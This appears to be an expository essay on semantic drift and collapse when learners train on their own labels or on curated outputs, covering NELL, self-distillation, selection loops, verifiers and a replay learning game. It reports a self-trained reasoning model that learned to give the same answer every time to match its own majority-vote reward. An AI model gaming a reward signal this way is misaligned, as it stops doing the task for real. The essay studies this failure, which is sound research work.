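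Suppose a learner sorts tools by blade width and accepts any tool within 1 millimetre of one it has already accepted. The pool contains one screwdriver at each whole-millimetre width from 3 to 8 and one chisel at each from 10 to 30. Starting from the 5-millimetre screwdriver, the learner accepts all the screwdrivers in three rounds and then stops, with exactly the right concept. If the pool also contains a 9-millimetre screwdriver that someone has sharpened for use as a chisel, the learner accepts it in round four, the narrowest chisel in round five and the widest in round 25. Each step looks reasonable, and the learner and its starting example are the same in both cases.

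### Growing word lists from a few seeds

Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they tried to build word lists for categories such as locations and weapons without writing them by hand. Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, used a procedure called bootstrapping, which started with a few seed words for each category. Their program looked for phrases where the seeds appeared, such as "headquartered in", and added other words that appeared in the same phrases. It then used the longer list to choose the next phrase.

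The program scored each phrase by

$$\frac{F}{N}\log_2 F$$

where $N$ is the number of different expressions that occurred in the phrase and $F$ is the number that matched the current list. The score favours phrases that find many members, even if they also find some wrong ones.

In one run on news articles about terrorism, the program began with a list of ten location words, including "Bolivia", "city" and "region". The fifth phrase it chose for finding more locations was "shot in". Five of the twelve expressions that followed it were already on the list, and the program added the other seven. Two of those were locations, but the rest were "head", "clash", "back", "air" and "left side".

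One of the five matches was Soyapango, a town in El Salvador that the program had correctly added two rounds earlier. Without it, the bad phrase "shot in" would have scored 0.67 instead of 0.97.

To limit the damage, Riloff and Jones kept only the five most reliable new expressions from each run, discarded the rest and started again from the enlarged list. On company web pages, the share of correct entries in the location list fell from 92 percent after ten rounds to 76 percent after fifty. For job titles, it fell from 71 to 46 percent. Accuracy fell further among new entries, with only 6 of the last 50 job titles correct.

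Curran, Murphy and Scholz (2007) named this shift in a list's meaning "semantic drift". McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of women's first names that turns into a list of flowers after it takes in Iris and Rose. According to Sterckx, Demeester and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation*, the drift gets worse as the number of iterations increases.

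### Cookies and computer files

The best-known case of semantic drift comes from the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that read web pages continuously. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) gave it 123 categories and 55 relations, each with 10 to 15 examples. In 67 days it added about 242,000 beliefs. Judges checked a sample of 100 beliefs from each third of the run and found 90 percent correct in the first, 71 percent in the second and 57 percent in the last.

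Carlson and colleagues attribute part of the decline to NELL finding the easiest facts first. But NELL also trained on its own mistakes, and this version never withdrew a belief it had accepted.

NELL, a machine learning project at Carnegie Mellon, classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good, according to a New York Times account quoted in the Moral Machines blog post *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010). Because NELL had already processed the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", it then classified files as probably baked goods too when it processed "I deleted my files". Tom Mitchell, who led the project, called the result a "whole avalanche of mistakes". Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL* confirms that the cookies error led to a chain of others.

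Carlson and colleagues describe a related error that began with a correct label, when NELL classified cookies as baked goods. The component that learned phrases then picked up "are enabled in", as in "cookies are enabled in your browser", and used it to propose "persistent cookies" as another baked good. A second component, which classified expressions by their spelling, accepted the proposal because it ended in "cookies". NELL was designed on the principle that separate components would seldom make the same mistake, but both made this one because "cookies" is ambiguous.

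The drift varied widely between concepts. In samples of 25 beliefs, every new record label was correct in all three periods, while precision for card games fell from 40 to 20 percent and then to zero. NELL added 2,472 new card game beliefs in the last period alone. Carlson and colleagues attribute the errors to the large amount of casino spam on the web. "Card game" does not seem a looser concept than "record label", so the difference probably comes from what surrounds each concept in the pool.

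NELL ran without help for its first six months, and about a quarter of its categories and relations fell well behind the others in accuracy. The researchers then began spending about five minutes every two weeks looking through each one and correcting obvious errors.

### When the seeds stop mattering

With enough rounds, simple bootstrapping forgets its seeds altogether. Komachi, Kudo and colleagues (2008) proved this in *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms*. In the simplest version, each phrase receives the total score of the words that occur in it, and each word then receives the total score of its phrases. Let $M$ be a table with a row for each phrase and a column for each word, with a 1 wherever the two occur together. One round changes the word scores $x_t$ to

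$$x_{t+1} = M^{\top}M\,x_t$$

and only their relative sizes matter.

Take three words, "bread", "cookies" and "files". Bread and cookies occur in "freshly baked", while cookies and files occur in both "deleted my" and "stored on the computer". The matrix is then

$$M^{\top}M = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&3&2\\0&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Starting from bread alone, the scores go from $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,1,0)$, then $(2,4,2)$, then $(6,18,12)$. By the third round, files outrank the only seed. As percentages of the total, the scores develop as follows:

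| Round | Seed "bread": bread / cookies / files | Seed "files": bread / cookies / files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| 1 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 50 |
| 2 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 10 / 50 / 40 |
| 4 | 14 / 50 / 36 | 13 / 50 / 37 |
| Limit | 13 / 50 / 37 | 13 / 50 / 37 |

Repeated multiplication by the same matrix moves almost any starting point toward one direction, the matrix's leading eigenvector. Here each round eventually removes about 73 percent of the remaining difference. The starting point stops affecting the result, as it does for Bayesian learners that converge to their prior, but here the collection of texts determines the limit. A person who wanted baked goods and one who wanted computer terms would end up with the same list in the same order.

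The result requires a chain of shared phrases linking the words. If "cookies" never appeared in the texts, bread and files would have no phrase in common, and a run starting from bread would never reach files.

Practical systems also differ from the simple version in accepting only a few words per round and stopping after a limited number of rounds. Their seeds can matter a great deal. McIntosh and Curran ran two bootstrapping algorithms on medical abstracts with ten random sets of correct seeds. For Basilisk, an older algorithm, average precision over the first 100 words ranged from 58 to 79 percent depending on the seeds. Lists grown from different seeds shared 18 percent of their first 100 words and 39 percent of their first 500. That increase is consistent with the seeds gradually losing influence, but longer lists drawn from a limited category would overlap more anyway.

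Discounting long chains is one way to preserve the influence of the seeds. If each round in the three-word example counts a tenth as much as the one before and the program adds up all the rounds, a run that starts from bread gives bread 84 percent of the total score, cookies 13 percent and files 3 percent. McIntosh and Curran instead compared each new word with the first words on the list and with the most recent ones, and blocked it if it resembled the recent ones much more. This raised precision by about 10 percentage points on long lists.

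### Why rival categories help

Curran, Murphy and Scholz proposed growing several categories at once and allowing each word and each phrase to belong to only one category. Murphy and Curran describe the procedure in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*. In each round, the program selects phrases for each category, then words, and discards any that it selected for more than one category.

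In the cookies example, suppose "bread" is the seed for baked goods and "files" is the seed for computing. The program assigns "freshly baked" to baked goods, and "deleted my" and "stored on the computer" to computing. "Cookies" then qualifies for both categories, so the program drops it and the two lists stay separate.

The method works because it supplies negative examples, which a learner that starts from positive examples lacks. Every computing word serves as a negative example for baked goods, without anyone having to label it "not a baked good". The method also removes the ambiguous items that connect one category to another. The resulting concept is close to Taylor and colleagues' suggested definition of a conservative concept, the set of unambiguously positive instances. However, it excludes some valid members, such as cookies, which are baked goods.

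Murphy and Curran concede that the assumption behind the method is "clearly false", because many words have several senses. "French", for instance, is both a nationality and a language. The method did well on narrowly defined categories, such as animals, and poorly on vague ones, such as cognition, which gives some support to the idea that conservative concepts drift less. But the animal category was narrow only in meaning. It had about 5,000 single-word members, and Murphy and Curran attribute its success to animal names occurring in more consistent phrases.

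Rival categories slow semantic drift but don't stop it. In McIntosh and Curran's tests, the precision of an improved version of the method fell from 90 percent for the first 200 words in each category to 62 percent for words 801 to 1,000. NELL also used mutually exclusive categories, but according to the account that Moral Machines quotes, it apparently didn't contain the facts about baked goods or the internet that would have corrected the cookies error.

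Someone therefore has to think of the right rival categories. Murphy and Curran added "stop classes", extra categories whose only purpose is to catch known kinds of drift, and average accuracy over the first 50 words rose from 69 to 75 percent. McIntosh, Yencken and colleagues (2011), in *Relation Guided Bootstrapping of Semantic Lexicons*, object that such hand-made categories introduce substantial human supervision. Naming a neighbouring category is still much less work than listing its members, but it requires someone to foresee what might go wrong, which conservative concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

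Known wrong answers can serve the same purpose when extracting relations, such as which company acquired which. In *Joint Bootstrapping Machines for High Confidence Relation Extraction*, Gupta, Roth and Schütze (2018) started with example phrases as well as example pairs, and trusted a group of phrases less if it matched pairs known to be wrong. Their method's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 across four relations, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method.

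### When a model's own labels are better than the originals

Self-labelling can also correct errors. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, studied two classes that a straight boundary can separate, with some training labels flipped at random. They proved that a model trained on these labels can become more accurate when retrained on its own predictions.

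Suppose 40 percent of the labels are wrong at random. Random errors partly cancel out, so with enough data the first model might still classify 90 percent of the examples correctly. If it relabels the training set, only 10 percent of the labels the second model trains on will be wrong.

The remaining errors are no longer random, because they all come from the same misplaced boundary, so relabelling again may help much less. NELL's errors were systematic from the start. Everything that people delete from a computer resembled its cookies in the same way, so the errors could not cancel out.

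Das and colleagues obtained larger gains in practice by retraining only on examples where the model's prediction agreed with the given label. This method reuses the original labels to check the model's predictions. NELL had no such check for its baked goods category.

### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a new model (the student) trains on the numerical outputs that an existing model of the same design (the teacher) gives for the same inputs. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. If each student reproduced its training labels exactly, the labels would never change. But most training includes some regularization, a penalty on complicated functions, so each round alters the labels a little.

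Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analysed this process in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. They treated the learned function as a sum of simple shapes, called basis functions, and proved that repeated self-distillation progressively limits how many of these the model can use. In a simplified version where the penalty has the same strength $c$ in every round, a shape keeps

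$$\left(\frac{d}{d+c}\right)^t$$

of its original size after $t$ rounds, where $d$ is large for shapes that the learner finds easy to represent. If $d = 9c$, the shape keeps 59 percent of its size after five rounds. If $d = c$, it keeps only 3 percent. A few rounds can thus remove noise that the first model had fitted by mistake, but too many rounds also remove real structure.

Self-distillation narrows the range of functions that the model can express, which doesn't necessarily narrow the concept. Suppose a burrito classifier accepts a broad region of possible burritos except for a small hole around the poisoned ones. The hole is a fine detail, so self-distillation may fill it in, and the classifier would then accept burritos it used to reject. Self-distillation may also remove a small island of unusual but valid burritos outside the main region, for the same reason. Both changes simplify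 the concept, but only the second makes it more conservative, and it does so by excluding rare valid cases.

### Losing minority groups

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied series of classifiers in which each learned from labels produced by the one before. They also studied loops that included generative models. Over the generations, the models could lose accuracy and fairness, and minority groups could become less well represented, even when the original data set was unbiased.

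An overall score can hide this. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population and half its members qualify for something. In every generation, the classifier rejects a fifth of the group members its predecessor accepted and makes no other errors. The first two generations disagree about only 1 percent of the population. After five rounds of relabelling, the classifier rejects two thirds of the group's qualified members, but it still agrees with the original labels for more than 96 percent of the population and would pass a stability test with a 5 percent tolerance.

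Wyllie and colleagues also tried choosing training batches that represented the groups more evenly. This reduced the unfairness, but it requires someone to know which groups to protect.

### Language models that label their own data

Language models have already learned many concepts before self-labelling starts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses these concepts to train models without any human labels for the task. Its algorithm searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict well from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. On tests of whether mathematical solutions were correct and whether statements were true, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels.

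The method failed when the intended concept was a made-up personal preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing made that rule more natural to the model than any other, so the model did no better than chance. Coherent labels can bring out a concept that the model already has, but they cannot identify which concept someone had in mind.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer run of such a loop. The model answered each problem many times, used the most common answer as the label, and received a reward for each answer that matched it. At first, both its reasoning and its labels improved. With prolonged training, its performance suddenly collapsed because it had learned to give the same answer each time, whether or not it was right.

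## When does the loop push a concept toward edge cases?

A loop steadily pushes a concept toward edge cases when it keeps outputs that score well on a measure that only partly tracks the concept. The self-trained model that ended up giving the same answer every time failed this way, because agreement with its own majority answer only partly tracks correctness.

Chance errors move a concept's centre at random, whereas selection moves it in the same direction every round, however large the samples are.

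### Keeping the larger of two outputs

Suppose a concept is a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model produces outputs in pairs, someone keeps the larger of each pair, and the next model fits a new bell curve to the outputs that remain. The larger of two draws lies on average $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564$ standard deviations above the mean. The spread of these larger draws is $s = \sqrt{1-1/\pi} \approx 0.826$ times the original spread. After $t$ rounds, the mean and standard deviation are therefore

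$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1-s^t}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma_t = s^t$$

The last column of the table applies this to screwdrivers with an average length of 20 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The manufacturer keeps the shorter of each pair because it is cheaper.

| Round | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of the original concept beyond the mean | Average screwdriver |
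|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 20 cm |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 29% | 17.2 cm |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.68 | 15% | 14.9 cm |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.38 | 2.3% | 10.0 cm |
| 10 | 2.76 | 0.15 | 0.3% | 6.2 cm |
| Limit | 3.24 | 0 | 0.06% | 3.8 cm |

In the limit, every output lies in a region that the first model reached about 6 times in 10,000, so the concept has both shrunk and moved to an edge. Some of the short screwdrivers produced along the way are rare but valid cases, but the procedure does not mark where these end and edge cases begin.

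The mean stops at 3.24 only because the learner fits a bell curve each round, which discards the longer upper tail of the selected outputs. A more accurate learner would drift further. If it reproduced the distribution of the selected outputs exactly, then after $t$ rounds its outputs would be distributed like the best of $2^t$ original draws. Their mean would be about 2.1 after five rounds, 3.25 after ten and 4.9 after twenty, and would keep rising without limit.

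The damage depends on what the score leaves out. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, as judged by the people who taught the concept, and the two follow a two-dimensional bell curve. After five rounds, the average score has risen by 2.0 of its original standard deviations, and average quality by only 1.0 of its own. The correlation has fallen to 0.22 because selection removes most of the variation in score but leaves most of the variation in quality. Quality still rises in this example because its relation to the score is a straight line, but real relations are often curved. A slightly shorter screwdriver may be handier, but one of 3.8 centimetres is useless for most screws.

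### What people pick

Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each prompt, and users choose one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a data set for training image models, collects the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if each model trains only on the pictures people picked from the previous model's output.

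They assume that every output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, and that a person who sees $K$ candidates picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If $K$ is large and the model learns its data exactly, one round changes the distribution to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

The advantage of a higher reward compounds with each round. Suppose a strange output starts with a probability of one in a million, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other output. Its probability rises to about 2 percent after 10 rounds, more than 50 percent after 14 and nearly 100 percent after 20.

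Ferbach and colleagues proved that the loop converges on the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. These outputs keep their original proportions to one another, and all others disappear. A smaller $K$ slows the process, since no output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round.

In one set of experiments, an image model trained on CIFAR-10 produced 50,000 pictures per round, and a selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the model came to produce almost only airplanes within ten rounds. Even a score that seems neutral can push a concept in a direction nobody chose. When the researchers instead rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, the classes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

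The theorem also implies that if people prefer larger numbers, a loop that starts from "odd numbers between 3 and 19" ends with only 19, and one that starts from "odd numbers below 100" ends with only 99. Neither concept is stable, but the narrower one ends on one of Yudkowsky's positive examples, while the looser one ends far from all of them.

### What real data changes

Ferbach and colleagues also analysed loops that add $\lambda$ selected outputs for every real example. The average of $e^r$ still rises above its level in the real data, so the real distribution is no longer a resting point. But if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the drift has a limit. Suppose that in some round no output is more than $c$ times as likely as in the real data. In the next round the factor is at most $(1+\lambda K c)/(1+\lambda)$, and repeating this calculation shows that it never exceeds

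$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda(K-1)}$$

With four candidates per choice and one selected output for every five real examples, no output ever becomes more than 2.5 times as common as it was in the real data, so the strange output that started at one in a million stays below three in a million. This guarantee no longer holds with one selected output for every three real examples. In practice, the loop may work with more selected outputs than the guarantee allows. In a run with one selected picture for every two real ones, the classes stayed roughly equally common while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

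Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) found the same threshold in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. They proved that when real or other reference data make up more than $1-1/K$ of the training set, the loop converges to a single endpoint, and small changes in the reward move that endpoint only slightly. With four candidates ($K=4$), reference data must make up more than three quarters of the training set to meet this condition.

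Without reference data, a tiny difference in reward can completely change the outcome. Two outputs with exactly the same reward both survive. If their rewards differ by 0.01, the ratio of the higher-reward output to the other grows about 22,000-fold after 1,000 rounds. The parts of a concept that remain could therefore depend on reward differences too small for anyone to notice.

### When the judges disagree

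People who select outputs rarely agree. Zhao and colleagues model this as random variation in the reward $r$, and with many candidates the loop favours the output with the highest average of $e^r$ across raters. If half the raters give an output a reward of 2 and the other half give it −2, that average is about 3.8. If everyone gives an output a reward of 1, it is about 2.7. A divisive output can therefore beat one that everybody likes moderately, even though its average reward is lower.

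Disagreement can also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which each choice follows one of two preferences at random, the first with probability $q$. The model keeps both groups of outputs, in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$, if the preferences favour well-separated outputs, but drifts to a compromise between them if they favour similar ones.

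The CIFAR-10 experiments support the first result only when the preferences have about equal weight. With a single preference, the variety of the final pictures was equivalent to about one class. Two equally weighted preferences gave the equivalent of three equally common classes, and five gave the equivalent of five or six. But when one of two preferences had a weight of 30 percent, the variety fell back to about one class, whereas a 30–70 split between two classes would have given the equivalent of 1.8. The minority preference had nearly vanished, which the theory for well-separated preferences doesn't predict.

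The order of selection matters too. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) considers a model owner who first chooses which outputs to train on, and a public that then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share. If some outputs are favourites of both, only those survive. This resembles keeping only the unambiguous members of a concept, but it is much stricter because an output must be a top choice for both sides, not merely acceptable.

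Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the owner and the public share no favourites, the owner determines which outputs survive and the public only chooses among those. This result depends on how their model feeds the public's choices back into training. If every round applied both preferences to the whole distribution with equal strength, the loop would settle on the outputs with the highest combined reward, and neither side would have priority.

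Some people may also select outputs to sabotage the result. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that the outcome depends on the covariance between the users' rewards and the saboteurs'. If it is positive, so that outputs one group favours tend to score well with the other, the loop still moves toward what users want, but if it is negative, the loop may move away. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, the model still produced a reasonable share of users' favourite classes when a fifth of their choices were reversed at random, although results varied greatly between runs. When the reversals were deliberate, it produced mostly the classes that users liked least.

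In this experiment, adding real data pulled the classes back toward their shares in that data and did not restore the users' preferences. That is a failure for a company that wants to please its users, but the right result for someone who wants to keep the original concept, since that person sees both groups' preferences as outside pressure.

### Does a verifier prevent the push?

Selection can also protect a concept if it removes bad outputs, and judging an answer is often easier than producing one. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) argues that a verifier, meaning a person or program that accepts or rejects outputs, can prevent collapse even if it makes many mistakes.

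In their main theoretical case, a model labels examples from two classes and gets a fraction $p$ wrong. The verifier keeps correct labels with probability $\varphi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Correct labels are in the majority among those it keeps if $(1-p)\varphi > p\psi$, or equivalently

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

With unlimited data, the next model is perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels is below this threshold and always wrong if it is above. For a verifier that keeps 90 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones, the threshold is 75 percent, so a data set with 70 percent wrong labels can still produce an accurate model.

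The formula uses average rates, which can hide an edge case. A verifier that accepts 30 percent of bad burritos overall may accept every burrito containing radioactive iodine. If those burritos also score well, selection will concentrate on the kind of error the verifier misses.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer that estimates the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its first answer was correct to within 1 percent in 20 percent of cases. Its top 50 answers included at least one that accurate in 60 percent of cases, but the model could not identify which one. A new model trained on 10 million unverified answers performed worse than the original, while training on answers selected by a perfect verifier nearly doubled the original model's accuracy.

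A better model is not always a better verifier. In a second test, Llama-2 generated news summaries, and training on those to which it assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original. Selecting from Llama-2's summaries with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as selecting at random.

These tests covered one round of retraining, but Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their mathematical model, the learner estimates the coefficients of a linear rule. The verifier has its own estimate of those coefficients and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. They proved that if the number of accepted points keeps growing, the learner converges on the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but doesn't change the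 estimate the learner reaches.

Early rounds can therefore be misleading. Suppose the right average length for a screwdriver is 20 centimetres, the first model's estimate is 18 and the verifier's is 21. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between model and verifier. After five rounds the model's estimate is 20.02, which is almost exactly right. After ten it is 20.68, and with more rounds it approaches the verifier's 21. Anyone who stopped after five rounds would wrongly conclude that verification had corrected the concept.

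Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a verifier judged most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model's FID improved to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained directly on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the model stopped improving early or even got worse. The improvement came from what the verifier had learned from real data, so a loop like this tests the verifier's concept at least as much as the model's.

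### Verifiers that have seen too little

A verifier can be accurate on examples like its own and still misjudge other parts of the concept. For instance, a hospital that checks synthetic scans against those of its own patients may reject valid scans of conditions it rarely treats. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* shows that such a verifier can make collapse worse, even when the loop keeps all earlier data.

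If each round's outputs are added to the earlier data without selection, a bell curve loses little of its spread. At 100 examples per round, its expected variance settles at about 98 percent of the original. The paper proves that if a verifier instead keeps only the outputs closest to some target, the mean moves to the target and the variance falls toward zero in proportion to a negative power of the number of rounds.

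Suppose the target is the centre of the concept and the verifier keeps the quarter of each round's outputs nearest to it. About 10 percent of the variance is left after ten rounds, and about 1 percent after 100. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the real data, which stay in the training set but make up only an eleventh of it after ten rounds, if each round adds a batch of selected outputs as large as the real data.

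When the target is away from a concept's centre, the loop moves the concept as well as shrinking it. In one experiment with CIFAR-10, the verifier's reference pictures were all airplanes, and it favoured pictures close to their average. The other nine classes quickly became less common.

The same verification method did worse than random selection when some classes were heavily overrepresented in its reference data. After ten rounds, it had lost more of the valid pictures, with a recall of 0.35 compared with 0.48 for random selection. When ten parties combined information about their separate collections without exchanging the pictures, recall reached about 0.58. For pictures of faces, however, even verifiers with skewed references did better than random selection, probably because faces share so much structure that a partial sample still represents the concept fairly well.

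### Searching a concept for its best example

A loop that selects among outputs slowly searches a concept for its highest-scoring member. If each model learns its data exactly, keeping the better of two outputs for thirty rounds is equivalent to picking the best of about a billion original outputs. Taylor and colleagues had warned that picking the object a classifier accepts most confidently leads to edge cases, and the selection loop also reaches them, through small steps that each look harmless.

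A comment under Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* explains why the best-scoring object is often bizarre. Acceptable burritos form a narrow, twisted region among all possible arrangements of atoms. Even among arrangements closer to an example burrito than the nearest other example is, most would be toxic and some would contain self-replicating machines. Another commenter suggested choosing burritos with low information content relative to good recipes. A reply pointed out that this would select small, cold, crystalline burritos rather than ordinary ones, because most of the information in a burrito describes the thermal disorder of its atoms.

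Taylor's alternative to such a search is to sample from the natural distribution $b$ and limit the bits of unnaturalness. The limit matters most when a machine can make only some burritos. If the system draws from $b$ but discards everything it cannot make, and the only burritos it can make are dangerous, it is certain to make a dangerous one. Restricting $b$ to a feasible set $F$ costs

$$u = -\log_2 b(F)$$

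bits, where $b(F)$ is the probability that a natural burrito falls in the set. If that happens once in a thousand burritos, the cost is about 10 bits, and the expected harm may be up to a thousand times the natural level. A system with a limit on $u$ would decline to make the burrito.

The same calculation applies to a loop. Keeping the better of two outputs can at most double an output's probability, so with exact learning each round adds at most one bit. A limit of five bits allows five rounds and caps the expected harm at 32 times the natural level. Mixing in real data keeps the total from growing with every round. In the earlier example with four candidates and one selected output for every five real ones, the factor of 2.5 corresponds to 1.3 bits, however long the loop runs.

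However, the measure treats all concentration alike. A generator that made only the most ordinary thousandth of burritos would also be about 10 bits unnatural, even if every one was safe. A limit on $u$ restrains both the shrinkage and the movement that selection causes, but a high value can come from either. The measure also depends on $b$. If the learned distribution already gives too much probability to tiny screwdrivers, staying close to it preserves the mistake.

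Taylor also points out that a distribution that is only slightly unnatural for one burrito can be very unnatural for a long series of them, because the bits add up across samples. At 1.3 bits each, a training set of 10,000 outputs could be 13,000 bits unnatural as a whole. This is especially relevant to retraining, because the model learns from the whole set. The cap still applies to the harm from each output separately, but it gives no useful protection against harm that depends on the whole set, such as a message spread across many burritos. Taylor suggests also limiting how unnatural the process that chooses the distribution may be, but does not work out how.

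## Does a conservative learner survive training on its own labels?

A conservative learner can survive training on its own labels if it remembers its earlier concepts and widens its concept only when a label cannot have come from one of them. This guarantee holds in a game that *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a model of systems that train on their own annotations. It is the closest result in learning theory to the conjecture that conservative concepts survive retraining.

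In each round of the game, the learner commits to a concept, and an adversary then picks an example and labels it. The label is either the true one or a replay, which is the label that one of the learner's earlier concepts would have given. The learner never finds out which it received. A mistake counts only if the label is true and differs from the learner's current prediction. The true concept belongs to a class $\mathcal{H}$ that the learner knows in advance.

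### Two learners on ten numbers

Take the numbers from 1 to 10 and eleven candidate concepts: "$k$ or more" for each $k$ from 1 to 10, and the empty concept, which accepts nothing. Suppose the true concept is "4 or more".

The conservative learner starts with the empty concept. When it receives a "yes" for a number it currently rejects, it moves to the smallest candidate that accepts that number. It ignores all other labels. One run might go as follows:

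| Round | Concept before | Number and label | Source of the label | Concept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 8, yes | truth | 8 or more |
| 2 | 8 or more | 8, no | replay from round 1 | 8 or more |
| 3 | 8 or more | 5, yes | truth | 5 or more |
| 4 | 5 or more | 6, no | replay from round 3 | 5 or more |
| 5 | 5 or more | 4, yes | truth | 4 or more |

The learner makes three mistakes and ends with the right concept. No later label can change that concept, because the true concept and all the learner's earlier concepts exclude every number below 4.

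The learner generally can't tell whether a label is a replay from one of its earlier concepts, but it can whenever the label contradicts its current concept. Its concept only grows, so every earlier concept also rejected the numbers it rejects now, and a "yes" for one of those numbers cannot be a replay. A "no" for a number it accepts must be a replay, because the learner accepts only numbers that true labels have already shown to belong to the true concept. In the worst case, the true concept is "1 or more" and the adversary presents 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, which causes ten mistakes.

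In ordinary online learning, where every label is true, a learner can do much better by halving. It predicts whatever most of the remaining candidates predict, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With eleven candidates, it makes at most three mistakes.

Halving fails almost at once with replays. Six of the eleven candidates accept 6, so the learner starts with "6 or more". Suppose the adversary presents 6 with the label "no". The label must be true because there is nothing to replay yet, so five candidates remain: "7 or more" up to "10 or more", and the empty concept. Three of them accept 9 but only two accept 8, so the learner moves to "9 or more".

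The learner has now both accepted and rejected 8, so either label for 8 could be a replay. Either could also be true, because the remaining candidates still disagree about 8. From the third round on, the adversary can present 8 every time with whichever label contradicts the learner's current prediction. If the learner keeps rejecting 8, it receives "yes" every time, and all those labels are true if the concept is "7 or more". If it switches back and forth, one of the two labels still comes up in at least half the rounds, and that label is true under some remaining candidate. A hundred such rounds therefore produce at least 50 mistakes, and a longer game produces proportionally more.

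### The trap region

Dmitriev and colleagues call the set of such examples the trap region. Let $V_t$ contain the candidates that fit every label that no earlier concept of the learner could have produced. An example $x$ is in the trap region at round $t$ if

$$f(x)\neq f'(x)\ \text{ for some } f,f'\in V_t \quad\text{and}\quad \hat h(x)\neq \hat h'(x)\ \text{ for some } \hat h,\hat h'\in\{\hat h_1,\dots,\hat h_{t-1}\}$$

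where $\hat h_1,\dots,\hat h_{t-1}$ are the learner's earlier concepts. In words, the truth about $x$ is still open, and the learner has already given both answers. Once an example is in the trap region during the first half of a game, an adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to the game's length.

The halving learner fell into the trap because a single label changed its answers for 6, 7 and 8 but determined the answer only for 6. Jumps like this make halving fast in ordinary learning, but under replay the adversary can later present an unsupported answer as evidence.

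NELL's cookies error had a similar cause, since the system used its own unsupported labels as evidence for further labels. The replay game is harsher because the adversary looks for the most damaging old label. It is also milder in one way, since the learner can recompute its past predictions exactly.

### The closure algorithm

The closure algorithm extends the conservative learner's rule to any class of concepts. When it receives a "yes" for an example $x_t$ that it rejects, it moves to the intersection of all candidates that contain both its current concept and the new example:

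$$\hat h_{t+1}=\bigcap\left\{h\in\mathcal H:\ \hat h_t\cup\{x_t\}\subseteq h\right\}$$

For convex shapes, this is the convex hull of the positive examples, the shape that a rubber band would form around them.

The number of mistakes depends on how many times such a concept can grow. The threshold dimension of a class, $\mathrm{ThD}$, is the largest $k$ for which there are examples $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and concepts $h_0,\dots,h_k$ such that $h_i$ accepts exactly the first $i$ of those examples. The ten numbers form such a sequence of length 10. Each time the closure algorithm makes a mistake, its concept grows to accept at least one more example in such a sequence, so it makes at most $\mathrm{ThD}$ mistakes.

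The general bound also allows the learner to start from something other than the empty concept. Choose a reference labelling $f$, which gives every example a default answer, and describe each candidate by the examples where it departs from $f$. Call the resulting class $\mathcal H^f$, and let $\overline{\mathcal H^f}$ contain all intersections of its members. The extended threshold dimension is the length of the longest ladder under the best possible $f$:

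$$\mathrm{ExThD}(\mathcal H)=\min_f\ \mathrm{ThD}\left(\overline{\mathcal H^f}\right)$$

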